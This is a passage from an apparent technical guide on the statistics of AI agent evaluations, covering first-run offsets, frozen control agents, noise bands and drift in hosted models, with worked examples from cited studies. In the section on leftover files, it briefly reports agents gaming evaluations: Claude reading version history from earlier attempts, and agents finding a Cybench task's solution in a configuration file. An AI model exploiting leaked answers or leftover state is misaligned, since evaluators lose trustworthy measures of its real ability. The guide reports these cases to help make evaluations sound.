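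The engineers need fresh tasks as well as fresh runs to support claims about new tasks. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 items that they had not used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used in the search, and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many of the gains. Stricter acceptance rules did not produce better final instructions in these experiments.

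### A first run with different content

The first run may also have used different task content. Some evaluations draw a new sample of tasks for each run, or vary the details of each task, so the difficulty can differ between the first run and later ones.

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot on 42 tasks. Each task comes in many layouts, which place the objects differently. The researchers evaluated their agent for eight rounds, each using the next layout of every task in a fixed order. For comparison, they grouped another team's published results, obtained with the benchmark's official harness, into the same eight sets of layouts. The last column is calculated from their averages.

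| Agent | First round | Mean of eight rounds | First round minus mean of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 32.3 | 28.7 | +4.1 |
| New harness, low reasoning effort | 35.9 | 34.5 | +1.6 |
| New harness, medium reasoning effort | 42.4 | 35.9 | +7.4 |

All three agents scored above their average in the first round. At medium effort, a single round has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the 7.4-point difference is 1.4 standard errors and would not be unusual on its own. The three differences are also not independent, because all the agents worked on the same layouts.

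The scores at low and medium effort rose and fell together over the eight rounds (correlation 0.84). Independent random error alone would produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, less than 1 percent of the time. A shared cause is therefore likely, and the layouts are the obvious candidate. Conditions on the day could have the same effect if both settings ran each round together, but they could not explain why the other team's results were also high on the first layouts. Wang and colleagues say they have not separated the difficulty of the layouts from run-to-run randomness. They could do so by repeating the first-round layouts several times and starting some sessions with a later set.

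The first round was also a poor guide to the effect of changes in the harness. When the researchers stopped each arm movement after 20 control steps, the first-round score fell from 43.5 to 42.4. On a larger evaluation set of 111 attempts, which includes the first round, the score rose from 34.7 to 38.0. Both agents worked on the same layouts each time, so a difference in difficulty does not explain the results. With one attempt per task, a few lucky or unlucky results can outweigh the effect of the change. One task awards either 0 or 100 points, and the agent passed it in four of the eight rounds at each effort setting. A 100-point change in one task moves the overall score by 2.4 points on average.

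Wang and colleagues responded by fixing the layouts in advance and using them for every version of the agent. Engineers who suspect that the content changed between runs can compare the first run's task files, random seeds and task order with those of the later runs. If any of these differ, they can rerun the agent on the original content.

### Cold caches and first-time installs

The first run on a new machine or server changes the conditions it started under. Evidence that this shifts agents' scores is limited, consisting mainly of single cases and experiments that did not compare first runs with later ones.

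One such condition is the state of the model server's cache. Many servers use prefix caching, which stores intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. The cache is empty, or cold, for the first request. Reused and recomputed results differ slightly because of rounding, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that the difference occasionally changes the next token. Repeated runs of an identical workload matched exactly, down to the probability of every token, when prefix caching was off. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that turning on prefix caching changed the generated text for 30 to 52 percent of prompts across three model families.

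These findings show that a cold cache can change what an agent does, but not that the change makes its results worse on average. The cache also warms up early in the first run, because most harnesses resend the whole conversation at every turn, so only the opening of each task is new to the server. Rounding differences are therefore a good explanation for why two runs diverge, but not for why a first run scores several points too low.

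A slow first run is a more plausible cause of a lower score, because attempts can hit time limits. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, prefix caching multiplied a server's throughput by between 1 and more than 5, depending on how much the prompts overlapped. The first run can also be slower if it has to download software packages that later runs find on the disk. Its logs would then contain more timeouts and longer installation steps, and the lost points would come from tasks that normally finish close to the limit. Anthropic measured a 6-point gap between strict and unlimited resources, so machine conditions can matter this much, but that experiment compared settings that were held constant.

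To test for a start-up effect, the engineers can run the agent on several new machines. On half of them, they first install the packages and send each task's opening prompt to the server. If the first scores differ from later ones only on the unprepared machines, the start-up conditions are the cause.

### Faults repaired after the first run

First runs often reveal faults in the harness, and engineers naturally repair them before the second. Later scores then come from a different instrument.

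Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. A newer model appeared to do much better than an older one on a test involving database queries. The newer model tended to add a clause limiting how many rows a query returns, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. The account gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it shows that a fault can lower one agent's score and barely affect another's. Repairing such a fault produces an agent-specific offset *d*.

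Changes that look harmless can also move the score. During the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, Tian and colleagues doubled the amount of text the model server could handle at once, from about 131,000 to 262,000 tokens. The same agent's average fell from 0.305 to 0.269. With four runs on each side, the fall is 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of a change. But the measurements were also made at different times, so the setting may not be the cause. The researchers calculated the agent's total progress from the lower figure.

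If a repair to the harness caused the offset, the scores shift when the software changes and stay shifted. The engineers can confirm this by running the old and new harnesses side by side. If the old one still produces the first score, the repair explains the offset. This check is easy if they saved the exact version of the harness used for every run, but often impossible otherwise.

### Files and memory left by earlier runs

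An agent can leave files, database entries or saved notes that help or hinder it in the next run. If it does, the first run may be the only correct one. Anthropic advises starting every attempt from a clean environment. In some of its internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier attempts.

Answers can also enter an environment by mistake. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that agents had found the solution to a task from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, in one of the task's configuration files. A leak like this can raise the score of every run in which the file is present, so it creates a first-run offset only if someone adds or removes the file after the first run.

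LatticeFlow, which publishes tests for AI systems, describes a direct check for leftover state. The evaluator writes a marker file and mentions a secret in one session, then starts a second session and asks the agent for both. The check fails if the marker appears in the result of any tool the agent uses, or if the agent knows the secret. A pass covers only the file and the secret, so the agent might still reach leftover state in a shared database or an account on an outside service.

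If useful files left over from earlier runs accumulate, the scores may keep rising after the second run, and the trajectories will show the agent reading files that the task did not supply. Leftover state can also lower the scores by filling the disk or crowding the database. If it caused the offset, the next run should return to the first run's level after the engineers reset everything. The effect of a change at the model provider would remain after a reset.

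### An order for the checks

The engineers should begin with checks that need no new runs. They compare the logs of the first and later runs for differences in software versions, settings, task files, error rates, timeouts and time per task. They also check how the score difference is spread across tasks. A gap that comes from three tasks using the same web server points to the server, while a small drop on most tasks points to something that affected the whole run.

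If the engineers compare enough log entries, they will always find some difference between the runs. They should treat it as only a possible cause of the offset until they have switched it on and off and seen the score change each time.

Next, they use the current grader to regrade the saved trajectories from the first run and some later runs. If the first run's new score agrees with the later ones, the grader had changed. Regrading can introduce errors, so they keep the original grades.

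The engineers start new runs only after that. They repeat the original setup several times from a clean state, with the old harness version, the original task content and empty caches. In the invented series from the first section, the first run scored 77.5 and seven later runs averaged 65. Comparing four clean reruns with those seven gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an offset of 7.5 points. Even if the offset is real, the engineers should not expect the reruns to average 77.5. They chose to investigate this run because its score was so high, so the measured offset is also subject to the winner's curse.

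Finally, the engineers swap the order of the agents. If agent A ran first in the first session, agent B runs first in the next. If the offset stays with whichever agent runs first, that suggests a start-up effect or leftover state. If it stays with agent A, the cause is something specific to that agent, such as its model service. The engineers have to reset the environment between sessions, or files left by one agent could affect the other.

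| Possible cause | Typical pattern | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | High scores fall, low scores rise, and the average of all versions stays the same | Rerun every version, including rejected ones |
| Different content | Agents that share the content shift together | Rerun the agent on the first run's content |
| Changed grader | Scores change although the trajectories do not | Regrade saved trajectories |
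| Cold cache or first-time installs | Slow steps and timeouts after every fresh start | Compare prepared and unprepared machines |
| Repaired fault | A lasting step when the software changes | Run the old and new harness side by side |
| Leftover files or memory | The first score returns after a full reset | Plant a marker, then reset between runs |

If the clean reruns match the later scores and the other checks find nothing, the engineers still can't be sure that the first score was due to chance. A busy server or a temporary model build could have affected the first run and left no trace in their logs, so the offset remains unexplained.

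### How a baseline 4 points too low creates a gain

Suppose an agent has a level of 50 and a known spread of 1.5 points. Something lowers its first run by 4 points, to 46.0, and the engineers use this score as the baseline. They then test a new version that is no better, and its three runs score 50.2, 49.3 and 50.5, an average of 50.0.

The apparent gain is 4.0 points. Its standard error is 1.5 × √(1 + 1/3), or 1.73 points, so the gain is 2.3 standard errors and *p* is 0.02. By the usual threshold, the engineers would report a significant improvement.

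If the baseline is 4 points too low, a new version with no improvement will look significantly better 64 percent of the time, instead of the usual 2.5 percent. Running the new version more times raises the chance of a false claim, up to 76 percent with unlimited runs, because the extra runs remove random error from the new version's average but don't correct the baseline.

The engineers now rerun the old agent three times and get 50.9, 49.1 and 51.2, an average of 50.4. The first run is 4.4 points below that, or 2.5 standard errors (*p* = 0.01). They work through the checks and find no cause. Their conclusion then depends on what they do with the first run:

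| Treatment of the first run | Old agent | New version | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it as the only baseline | 46.0 | 50.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 to +7.4 |
| Keep all the runs | 49.3 | 50.0 | +0.7 | −1.5 to +2.9 |
| Drop the first run of each agent | 50.4 | 49.9 | −0.5 | −3.2 to +2.2 |
| Drop both and add the offset to the uncertainty | 50.4 | 49.9 | −0.5 | −6.2 to +5.2 |

### Reporting an offset that stays unexplained

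A team can drop the first run under a rule fixed in advance, such as treating every agent's first run on a new setup as a warm-up. This protects against start-up effects and prevents the team from choosing the more flattering result. The rule has to apply to both agents, so each loses one run. If later runs benefit from leftover files, the rule is wrong because it discards the only clean measurement.

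Dropping the first run after seeing the scores is harder to defend. If a team drops the first baseline run only when that lowers the baseline, it understates an ordinary agent's level by 0.28 times the spread when there are two runs and 0.12 times when there are four. These biases are modest, but they always favour the new version, and the published interval does not account for them.

Keeping the run requires no judgement about which data are valid, and is right if the low score was bad luck. If the offset was real, a quarter of it remains in the four-run average, which makes the old agent look about 1 point too weak here. The odd run also raises the old agent's estimated spread from 1.1 to 2.4 points, so a team that doesn't already know the spread could miss a real improvement.

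Some benchmarks use medians to limit the effect of an odd run. *Accelerate Bench*, for example, reports the median of three results for each task. But a median measures something different from an average. The agent Hy3 scored between 11.16 and 12.17 in its three rounds, yet its reported score was 9.76. When an agent does well on a task in only one of three attempts, the median does not reflect that success.

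Reporting the result with and without the first run lets readers see how much that run affects it. In the example, both intervals include zero, so neither analysis supports a claim of improvement. If the two analyses had disagreed, the engineers would have had no reliable result, and running both agents more times would have been more useful than arguing over one score. Readers may quote whichever figure they prefer, so the team should name its main analysis and say whether it chose that analysis before seeing the data.

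The most cautious treatment adds the offset to the stated uncertainty. The last row of the table assumes an unknown shift in the comparison, equally likely to be anywhere between −4.4 and +4.4 points. Such a shift has a standard deviation of 4.4/√3, or 2.5 points, which the engineers combine with the random error of 1.4 points to get 2.9. This is reasonable if the same unknown cause might have affected the later runs. If it affected only the first run, the interval is much too wide and could hide a valuable improvement. The calculation also uses only one observed offset, so it gives only a rough idea of how large the next one might be.

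For most comparisons, the best main result comes from fresh runs of both agents in the same period, with the all-runs figure beside it. The wider interval is better suited to decisions where a false claim would do serious harm, such as whether a safety score has really improved. In either case, the team should publish every score in order, the offset with its interval, and the checks it ran. In the example, the offset is −4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −7.8 to −1.0. If the first run after the next fresh setup is also low, the engineers can use these records to treat both cases as a possible start-up effect and test for it directly.

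## Using control agents to bound the movement of untouched systems

If engineers compare a new version's score from this month with the old version's score from last month, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the new code. Evaluating an unchanged control agent in both months shows how far scores moved without new code.

Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested whether a small coding agent solves more tasks when the harness reminds it of its latest finding. On 48 tasks, the agent solved 25 without the reminder and 29 with it, a gain of 8.3 points. When Renor ran the agent without the reminder a second time, it solved 28, so its score rose by 6.3 points with nothing changed. In that second run, it also solved all five tasks that only the reminded agent had solved in the original comparison. On 50 further tasks, the agent scored 10 points lower with the reminder. Over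 all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it.

### Choosing the controls

Engineers should choose the controls before they see any scores. Suppose a team has eight equally good agents whose scores have the same 4.3-point spread as the bug-fixing agent's. The team runs each agent once, then works on the four with the lowest scores and keeps the other four as controls. Even if the work has no effect, the low scorers will rise by 3.1 points on average in the next run and the controls will fall by 3.1, so the work will seem to have added 6.2 points. Choosing at random which agents to change removes this bias.

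A team with only one agent to change can use a copy of its current version as a control. Any further controls should resemble that agent as closely as possible. They need the same model provider, harness and tasks, so that a change in the service, the time limits or the grader affects them and the agent in much the same way.

Some agents' scores also vary less between runs than others'. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran four unchanged agent configurations three times each on two benchmarks and reported the same order of stability on both, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Three runs give a poor estimate of any one configuration's spread, but the agreement between benchmarks suggests that a very stable control would make the band too narrow for a less stable agent.

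The controls should score in the middle of the range. An agent that always passes 38 of 40 tasks and passes the other two half the time has a spread of only 1.8 points, which is a poor guide to how much an agent with 12 uncertain tasks will vary. A control near 100 percent also has little room to rise when a larger memory limit makes the tasks easier, and one near 0 percent has little room to fall when a grader becomes stricter.

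However, an agent with a mid-range average score may still move little between runs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, ran an unchanged agent 12 times on 40 questions about a manufacturer's data. Its score stayed between 35 and 45 percent, but it failed at least 15 questions every time and passed at least 6 every time, so at most 19 could contribute to the spread. Two or three trial runs are enough to estimate how many tasks have uncertain results.

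Tasks can also become less informative as models improve. In *SPRING-5*, Huang (2026) tested agents on 20 software tools with deliberately faulty documentation. For four of the tools, the faults barely affected a stronger model but made a weaker one use 4 to 18 times the ideal number of calls, by a measure that heavily penalizes wrong answers. Huang recommends naming such tasks in the results, because averaging them with the others hides how little they can show.

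### Keeping the controls frozen and interleaving the runs

A control stays frozen if it keeps the same settings throughout the study and starts every run from a clean state, as in a measurement of the spread. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures how much written instructions help agents, gives each run a new session, working directory and memory store. Runs don't share histories or caches, and no run's output is fed into a later one. The benchmark uses this mode for its main results because the three repeats are exchangeable only if the agent can't learn from one run to the next.

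Engineers often edit a harness that the control agents also use, so they need to check that their changes don't affect the controls. Renor rebuilt the unchanged agent after each revision and confirmed that the files were identical. Renor also replayed 33 model requests from before and after adding the reminder feature. All 33 matched apart from random identifiers, so the new code had not altered the agent that was meant to run without it.

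Runs of the changed agents and the controls should alternate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) does this in a test of language-model judges. The judges assessed 2,100 code changes in three forms: alone, with the agent's closing message about that change, and with the same agent's closing message about a different issue. They assessed the three forms of each change one after another in random order, so a shift in the judge's service during the study would affect each form about equally.

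When agents run in separate batches, a difference in their scores may come from something that changed between the batches, and more runs can't rule that out. This was the problem with the translated documents in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also compared a larger model with runs of a smaller one from the day before. The larger model led by 7.1 standard errors, which rules out random error as the explanation, but the standard error doesn't account for anything that changed at the hosting service overnight.

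The message about a different issue in the judge experiment is a placebo, meaning an irrelevant change of about the same size as the real one. Experiments on agents can also need a placebo. In Renor's experiment, the reminder feature added about 2,000 tokens to every request, and on one of the services the harness had to shorten the conversation 45 times with the reminder and 23 times without it. A frozen control can't separate the benefit of the reminder from the effect of a longer prompt, but an agent that receives 2,000 tokens of irrelevant text could.

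### The band for one more untouched agent

Suppose a team evaluates four controls in March and again in April, and their scores change by +1, −2, +3 and 0 points. To find how far one more untouched agent might move, the engineers can use the prediction interval that they used for a first run, replacing scores with changes. The four changes average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2.08. With 3 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 3.18, so the margin is

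3.18 × 2.08 × √(1 + 1/4) = 7.4 points

The 95 percent noise band runs from −6.9 to +7.9 points. If a changed agent gains 6 points, the team can't rule out that the agent would have gained as much without the change, even though no control moved by more than 3 points.

The calculation treats the changed agent as if it were a fifth control. This is reasonable only if the agent would have varied as much as the controls and been subject to the same shared effects. It also assumes that score changes are normally distributed, which four values are too few to confirm.

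The band shifts with the controls' average change. If a stricter grader had lowered every April score by 5 points, the controls would have changed by −4, −7, −2 and −5, an average of −4.5, and the band would run from −11.9 to +2.9. A changed agent that gained 4 points would then fall outside the band, and the best estimate of its improvement would be 8.5 points.

More controls or more runs narrow the band. The table gives the typical margin in points for agents with a run-to-run spread of 1.5, assuming every agent has the same number of runs at each measurement.

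| Controls | 1 run each | 2 runs each | 4 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.0 | 23.3 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Two controls are nearly useless because two values give such a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Going from four controls to eight narrows the band as much as doubling the runs of every agent. Beyond eight, adding runs helps more than adding controls, if random error is the only source of variation.

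If each agent also has its own random shift each day, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the typical margin for four controls with four runs each rises from 3.8 to 6.3 points. Unlimited runs of those four controls would only reduce it to 5.0, while eight controls with four runs each would reduce it to 4.4.

Controls also become more useful each time the team measures them again. After five measurements, the team can subtract each control's average and each measurement's average from the scores and estimate the spread from what remains. With four controls, this gives 12 degrees of freedom instead of 3. With one run per measurement, the typical margin for a change between two measurements falls from 7.5 to 5.2 points. Several changed agents can share the same controls, so the team doesn't need to run a separate set for each.

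Testing several changed agents at once calls for a wider band. With five changed agents, the engineers can use a 99 percent interval for each to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less. For the four controls in the example, this raises the margin from 7.4 to 13.6 points.

A real improvement can fall inside even a good band. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's larger model outscored the smaller one by 0.87 times the run-to-run spread. For an agent with a spread of 1.5, that would be 1.3 points, less than every margin in the table. When they compared single runs, the smaller model still won 28 percent of the time.

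### *Trace Evolution Bench* and its frozen condition

*Trace Evolution Bench* tests whether agents improve by studying their own trajectories. Its main test uses 40 coding tasks that the agents never train on. An agent first attempts all 40, then goes through three rounds of learning. In each round, it works on other tasks, and a language model turns the trajectories into new text for the agent's prompt. The agent keeps the text unless its score on 20 validation tasks falls. After each round, it attempts the 40 tasks again, which gives four scores in total.

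Li and colleagues compared three ways of writing the text, based on published methods. GEPA revises a single instruction, ACE builds up a playbook, and ExpeL collects lessons from successes and failures. A frozen agent went through the same rounds without changing. Each condition ran three times, with a numbered seed that sets the order of the training tasks. The frozen agent with DeepSeek V4 Pro produced these scores:

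| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Pass 2 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| Pass 3 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Pass 4 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.5 |
| Gain | −7.5 | −2.5 | −10.0 |
| Band | 7.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

The gain is the last score minus the first, and the band is the highest of the four scores minus the lowest. For each method, the benchmark then calculates a paired excess:

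excess = gain of the method − gain of the frozen agent with the same model and seed

An excess counts as an improvement only if it is larger than that seed's band. The table gives each method's own gain, followed by its excess.

| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +7.5, +15.0 | +12.5, +15.0 | −22.5, −12.5 |
| ACE | +12.5, +20.0 | +7.5, +10.0 | 0.0, +10.0 |
| ExpeL | +7.5, +15.0 | +5.0, +7.5 | +10.0, +20.0 |
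| Band | 7.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

Seven of the nine excesses are positive and larger than their bands. The pattern did not recur with the other two models. Two of eight comparable results lay above their bands with GLM, and one of seven with MiniMax. The benchmark treats the other three results as not comparable because the method's first score differed from the frozen agent's by at least 10 points.

### How often an ineffective method lands outside the band

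A band based on four scores is too narrow. If five passes are exchangeable, the fifth has a one-in-five chance of being the highest and the same chance of being the lowest, so it falls within the range of the other four only three times in five. Li and colleagues later ran the frozen agent two more times per seed on a separate set of office tasks, and one seed's band widened from 7.5 to 12.5 points.

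The excess also varies more than a single score, because it combines the first-pass and last-pass scores of both the method and the frozen agent. If each score has a spread of *σ*, the four variances add up to 4*σ*², so the excess has a standard deviation of 2*σ*. The range of four normally distributed scores averages 2.06*σ*. If the band always had this average width, 30 percent of methods with no effect would land outside it, half above and half below. The real rate is slightly higher because some bands are narrow by chance.

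By that calculation, about two of the 15 comparable results with GLM and MiniMax should fall above their bands by chance. Three did, so the count is not evidence that the methods helped those models.

For DeepSeek, the bar was especially low because the frozen scores fell. On seed 42, the fall of 7.5 points equalled the band, so any method that solved at least one more task at the end than at the start counted as an improvement. On the other two seeds, two more tasks were enough. Given that the 12 frozen scores have a spread of about 4.0 points around their seeds' averages, an ineffective method would reach the bar about 40 percent of the time on seed 42 and 25 percent on the others. We would therefore expect roughly three of the nine results to count as improvements even if no method worked. Seven did, so some of the methods probably helped DeepSeek.

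Using the same estimate of the spread, a 95 percent band for the excess would be about 18 points either way. Only two of the nine results fall outside it, ACE on seed 42 and ExpeL on seed 44.

Counting results outside their individual bands also ignores how consistent the results are. ExpeL had a positive excess in all eight of its comparable results across the three models, averaging 12.5 points. If the signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all eight would match less than 1 percent of the time for a given method, and about 2 percent of the time for at least one of three methods. This consistency is better evidence of a real benefit on the coding tasks than any single excess, although ExpeL did no better than the frozen agent on the manufacturing questions.

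### When subtracting the frozen score helps

The nine DeepSeek excesses average 11.1 points, of which 4.4 come from the methods' own gains and 6.7 from the fall in the frozen agent's scores. Subtracting that fall is right if the service became worse for every agent during the study, because the decline would have lowered the methods' scores too. But if the frozen agent scored low in its last pass by chance, subtracting the fall makes the methods look better than they are.

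Using the same seed doesn't give the frozen agent and the method the same random variation, because the seed sets the order of the training tasks and doesn't affect the hosted model's random choices. Subtracting the frozen agent's change in score from the method's can remove only the effect of a shift in conditions that affected both, such as a change in the service while both were running.

The frozen agent's last pass was its lowest on all three seeds. By chance alone, a pass named in advance would be lowest on all three with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. If any pass that was lowest or highest on all three seeds would have been equally notable, the probability is about 1 in 8. On seed 44, which had the largest drop, 8 tasks that had succeeded failed in the last pass, and 3 that had failed succeeded. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would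 have a probability of 0.23, so even this 12.5-point drop may be chance.

The office tasks give a clearer answer. There, too, the benchmark ran three methods and a frozen agent with DeepSeek on three seeds. These are the average scores over the seeds:

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 29.2 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Three methods | 30.6 | 29.2 | 33.1 | 40.8 |

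The methods' scores rose by 10.3 points, which would look like an improvement without a control, but the frozen agent's score rose by 10.8. In 11 of the 12 series, the last pass had the highest score or tied for it, which is very unlikely if scores were unrelated to the order of the passes. A shared effect is more plausible, though its cause is unknown. It apparently didn't last, since six additional runs of the frozen agent averaged 27.5. Subtracting the frozen agent's gain is justified here, and it leaves an average excess of −0.6 points.

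Comparing the last scores directly would have reduced the noise in both sets of tasks. Every series starts with the same agent, so the first scores differ only by random error, and subtracting them adds that error to the comparison. A method's last score minus the frozen agent's last score has a standard deviation of 1.41*σ* instead of 2*σ*, and the subtraction still removes a shared shift.

First scores are more useful when agents start at different levels. The agents in *Accelerate Bench* started at between 12 and 36 points, so comparing only their final scores would mostly reflect which model each one used. When the starting levels differ only a little, a regression can adjust for the first score without subtracting all of it. A World Bank blog post on randomised trials recommends this adjustment when earlier and later measurements are weakly correlated, because it can detect much smaller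 effects than plain subtraction.

One result that Li and colleagues excluded shows how a low first score can inflate an agent's measured gain. The ExpeL agent with GLM and seed 42 rose from 5 percent in its first pass to 72.5 percent in its last, while the frozen agent went from 72.5 to 70 percent. ExpeL's change therefore exceeded the frozen agent's by 70 points, although their last scores differed by only one task. The check on first scores rightly rejected this excess.

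The same check may also have removed a real improvement. With MiniMax and seed 43, GEPA began at 27.5 percent and ended at 72.5, while the frozen agent began and ended at 37.5. The run was excluded because the first scores differed by 10 points, but GEPA finished 35 points ahead. GEPA made no similar gain on the other two seeds, so this result needs to be repeated.

### Items that happened to stay unchanged

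Teams sometimes save money by using whatever remained unchanged in a study as the control. Huang tried this in *SPRING-5*, where several methods rewrote the faulty documentation of the 20 tools to help agents use them with fewer calls. A method often left some tools' documentation untouched. Huang compared the number of calls agents needed for those tools with the number in the baseline run, and any difference was noise because the documentation was identical.

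Huang also measured the noise directly by evaluating the original documentation of all 20 tools many times and comparing separate groups of these runs. In both cases, a false win is a comparison in which identical documentation appears at least 10 percent cheaper.

| Model | Way of estimating the noise | Tools covered | False wins | 95% band for the cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | Unedited tools only | 20 of 20 | 11.7% | 0.63 to 1.34 |
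| GPT-5.6 luna | Repeated runs of every tool | 20 of 20 | 11.9% | 0.64 to 1.56 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | Unedited tools only | 11 of 20 | 0.0% | 0.92 to 1.17 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | Repeated runs of every tool | 20 of 20 | 9.2% | 0.71 to 1.41 |

With luna, every tool went unedited at least once, and the two estimates roughly agree. With sol, only 11 of the 20 tools ever went unedited, and their results varied less from run to run, with an average standard deviation of 0.026 compared with 0.134 for the other nine. The methods tend to edit a tool's documentation when something goes wrong in a session, which happens more often with tools whose results vary a lot. The unedited tools therefore gave a band that was much too narrow for sol.

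The sol estimate from unedited tools rests on only 24 comparisons. If these were independent and the true rate was 9.2 percent, a set of 24 would contain no false wins about 10 percent of the time, so their absence alone is weak evidence of the bias. The fivefold difference in standard deviation is stronger evidence. Huang originally concluded from the narrow band that sol was much steadier than luna, but their directly measured bands largely overlap.

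The same bias can arise when a team picks its controls at the end of a study. Engineers tend to leave an agent alone when its scores look stable, so the agents they never changed will show less movement than the others would have if left unchanged.

### A rule written before the test

Galeone and colleagues ran an optimisation experiment on the finance agent whose seven identical runs met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria. They used a program that reads the agent's trajectories, proposes one change per round and keeps the change if a single run shows enough improvement. They ran the program once to reduce the agent's cost and once to raise its accuracy, both times on the same 18 questions. They then tested the final versions on nine questions the program had never used.

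Before each test, they wrote down what would count as success. They would count an accuracy gain as real only if its whole 95 percent confidence interval lay above zero, and a cost saving only if the whole interval for the ratio of new to old cost lay below 0.83. They used 0.83 because the unchanged agent's total cost had once fallen to that fraction of the previous run's. This limit is rough because it is the most extreme of only five ratios. However, those ratios came from single runs, and the test used the total of three runs, which should vary less.

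In the cost test, the unchanged and optimised agents ran back to back three times, with the order reversed in the second repetition. The unchanged agent cost $71.17 in total and the optimised one $24.27, or 0.34 times as much, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.58. The saving passed the test easily, and most of it came from using a cheaper model to extract facts from company filings. The optimised agent's share of criteria met was 3.7 percentage points lower, with an interval for the change of −8.9 to +1.1, so the experiment does not rule out a substantial loss of accuracy.

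The accuracy run looked just as successful on the original 18 questions, but its score was within the range expected from another unchanged run. It met 130 criteria, up from 109, a gain of 14 points. The 109 was the second-lowest score of the seven unchanged runs, which averaged 115.4 and gave a 95 percent prediction interval of 99 to 132 for one more run. The next two versions kept the new instructions, added another paragraph and met only 113 and 117 criteria.

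On the nine new questions, the optimised agent met 175 of 270 criteria over three runs, compared with 171 for the unchanged agent. The gain shrank from 14 points to 1.5, with an interval from −5.3 to +7.2, so it failed the test. Zeng and colleagues found a similar loss in their own experiments. When they evaluated the agents again, apparent gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points became changes of between −3.2 and +0.4.

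The accuracy test had a weaker control than the cost test because Galeone and colleagues reused the unchanged agent's runs from the cost test instead of running it again alongside the optimised agent. An improvement in the model service between the two periods could therefore have produced the 1.5-point gain, and a decline could have hidden part of a real gain.

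## Detecting drift over weeks when nothing was changed

Running a control agent in March and again in April shows how far its score moved, but not whether it moved gradually, in one step or only on the day of the April run. To find out, engineers have to run the unchanged agent on a regular schedule and check each score as it arrives.

### What can move under a frozen agent

Freezing an agent fixes only the files and settings that the engineers control. The company that hosts the model can change the model or the software that runs it while keeping the same model name. Websites change their layout, search engines return different results, and package servers offer newer versions of the libraries an agent installs. Someone may replace a machine or correct the grader. Providers update the language models used as judges, and human reviewers join, leave or become stricter.

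Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a hosted model got worse while its name stayed the same. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts, which degraded the responses. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. Two more faults, introduced on August 25 and 26, disrupted the choice of tokens, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing error on September 4.

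Anthropic's own evaluations had not caught the problem. The company says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If misrouting made an attempt 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, the average score would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8 percent of attempts affected, and by 3.2 points with 16 percent affected. Neither drop would stand out in a single run of the bug-fixing agent, which has a run-to-run spread of 4.3 points.

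The routing error barely affected the same model on other services. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. A team that ran one agent through two of these services could have compared the scores and traced any difference between them to the service.

The harness can also change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. The first lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. The second contained a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The third added an instruction to keep messages short. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from that instruction, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3 percent drop. Programs that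 called the model directly were unaffected. Evaluators can avoid much of this drift by using the same harness version for every run and setting the reasoning effort themselves.

### How often hosted models change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses programs use to access companies' models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little between identical requests, so they compared averages over 24 hourly samples with averages over the next 24. They flagged a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

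They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that average rate, an endpoint has about a 12 percent chance of changing during an eight-week study. The rate ranged from 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. OpenAI's endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be stable.

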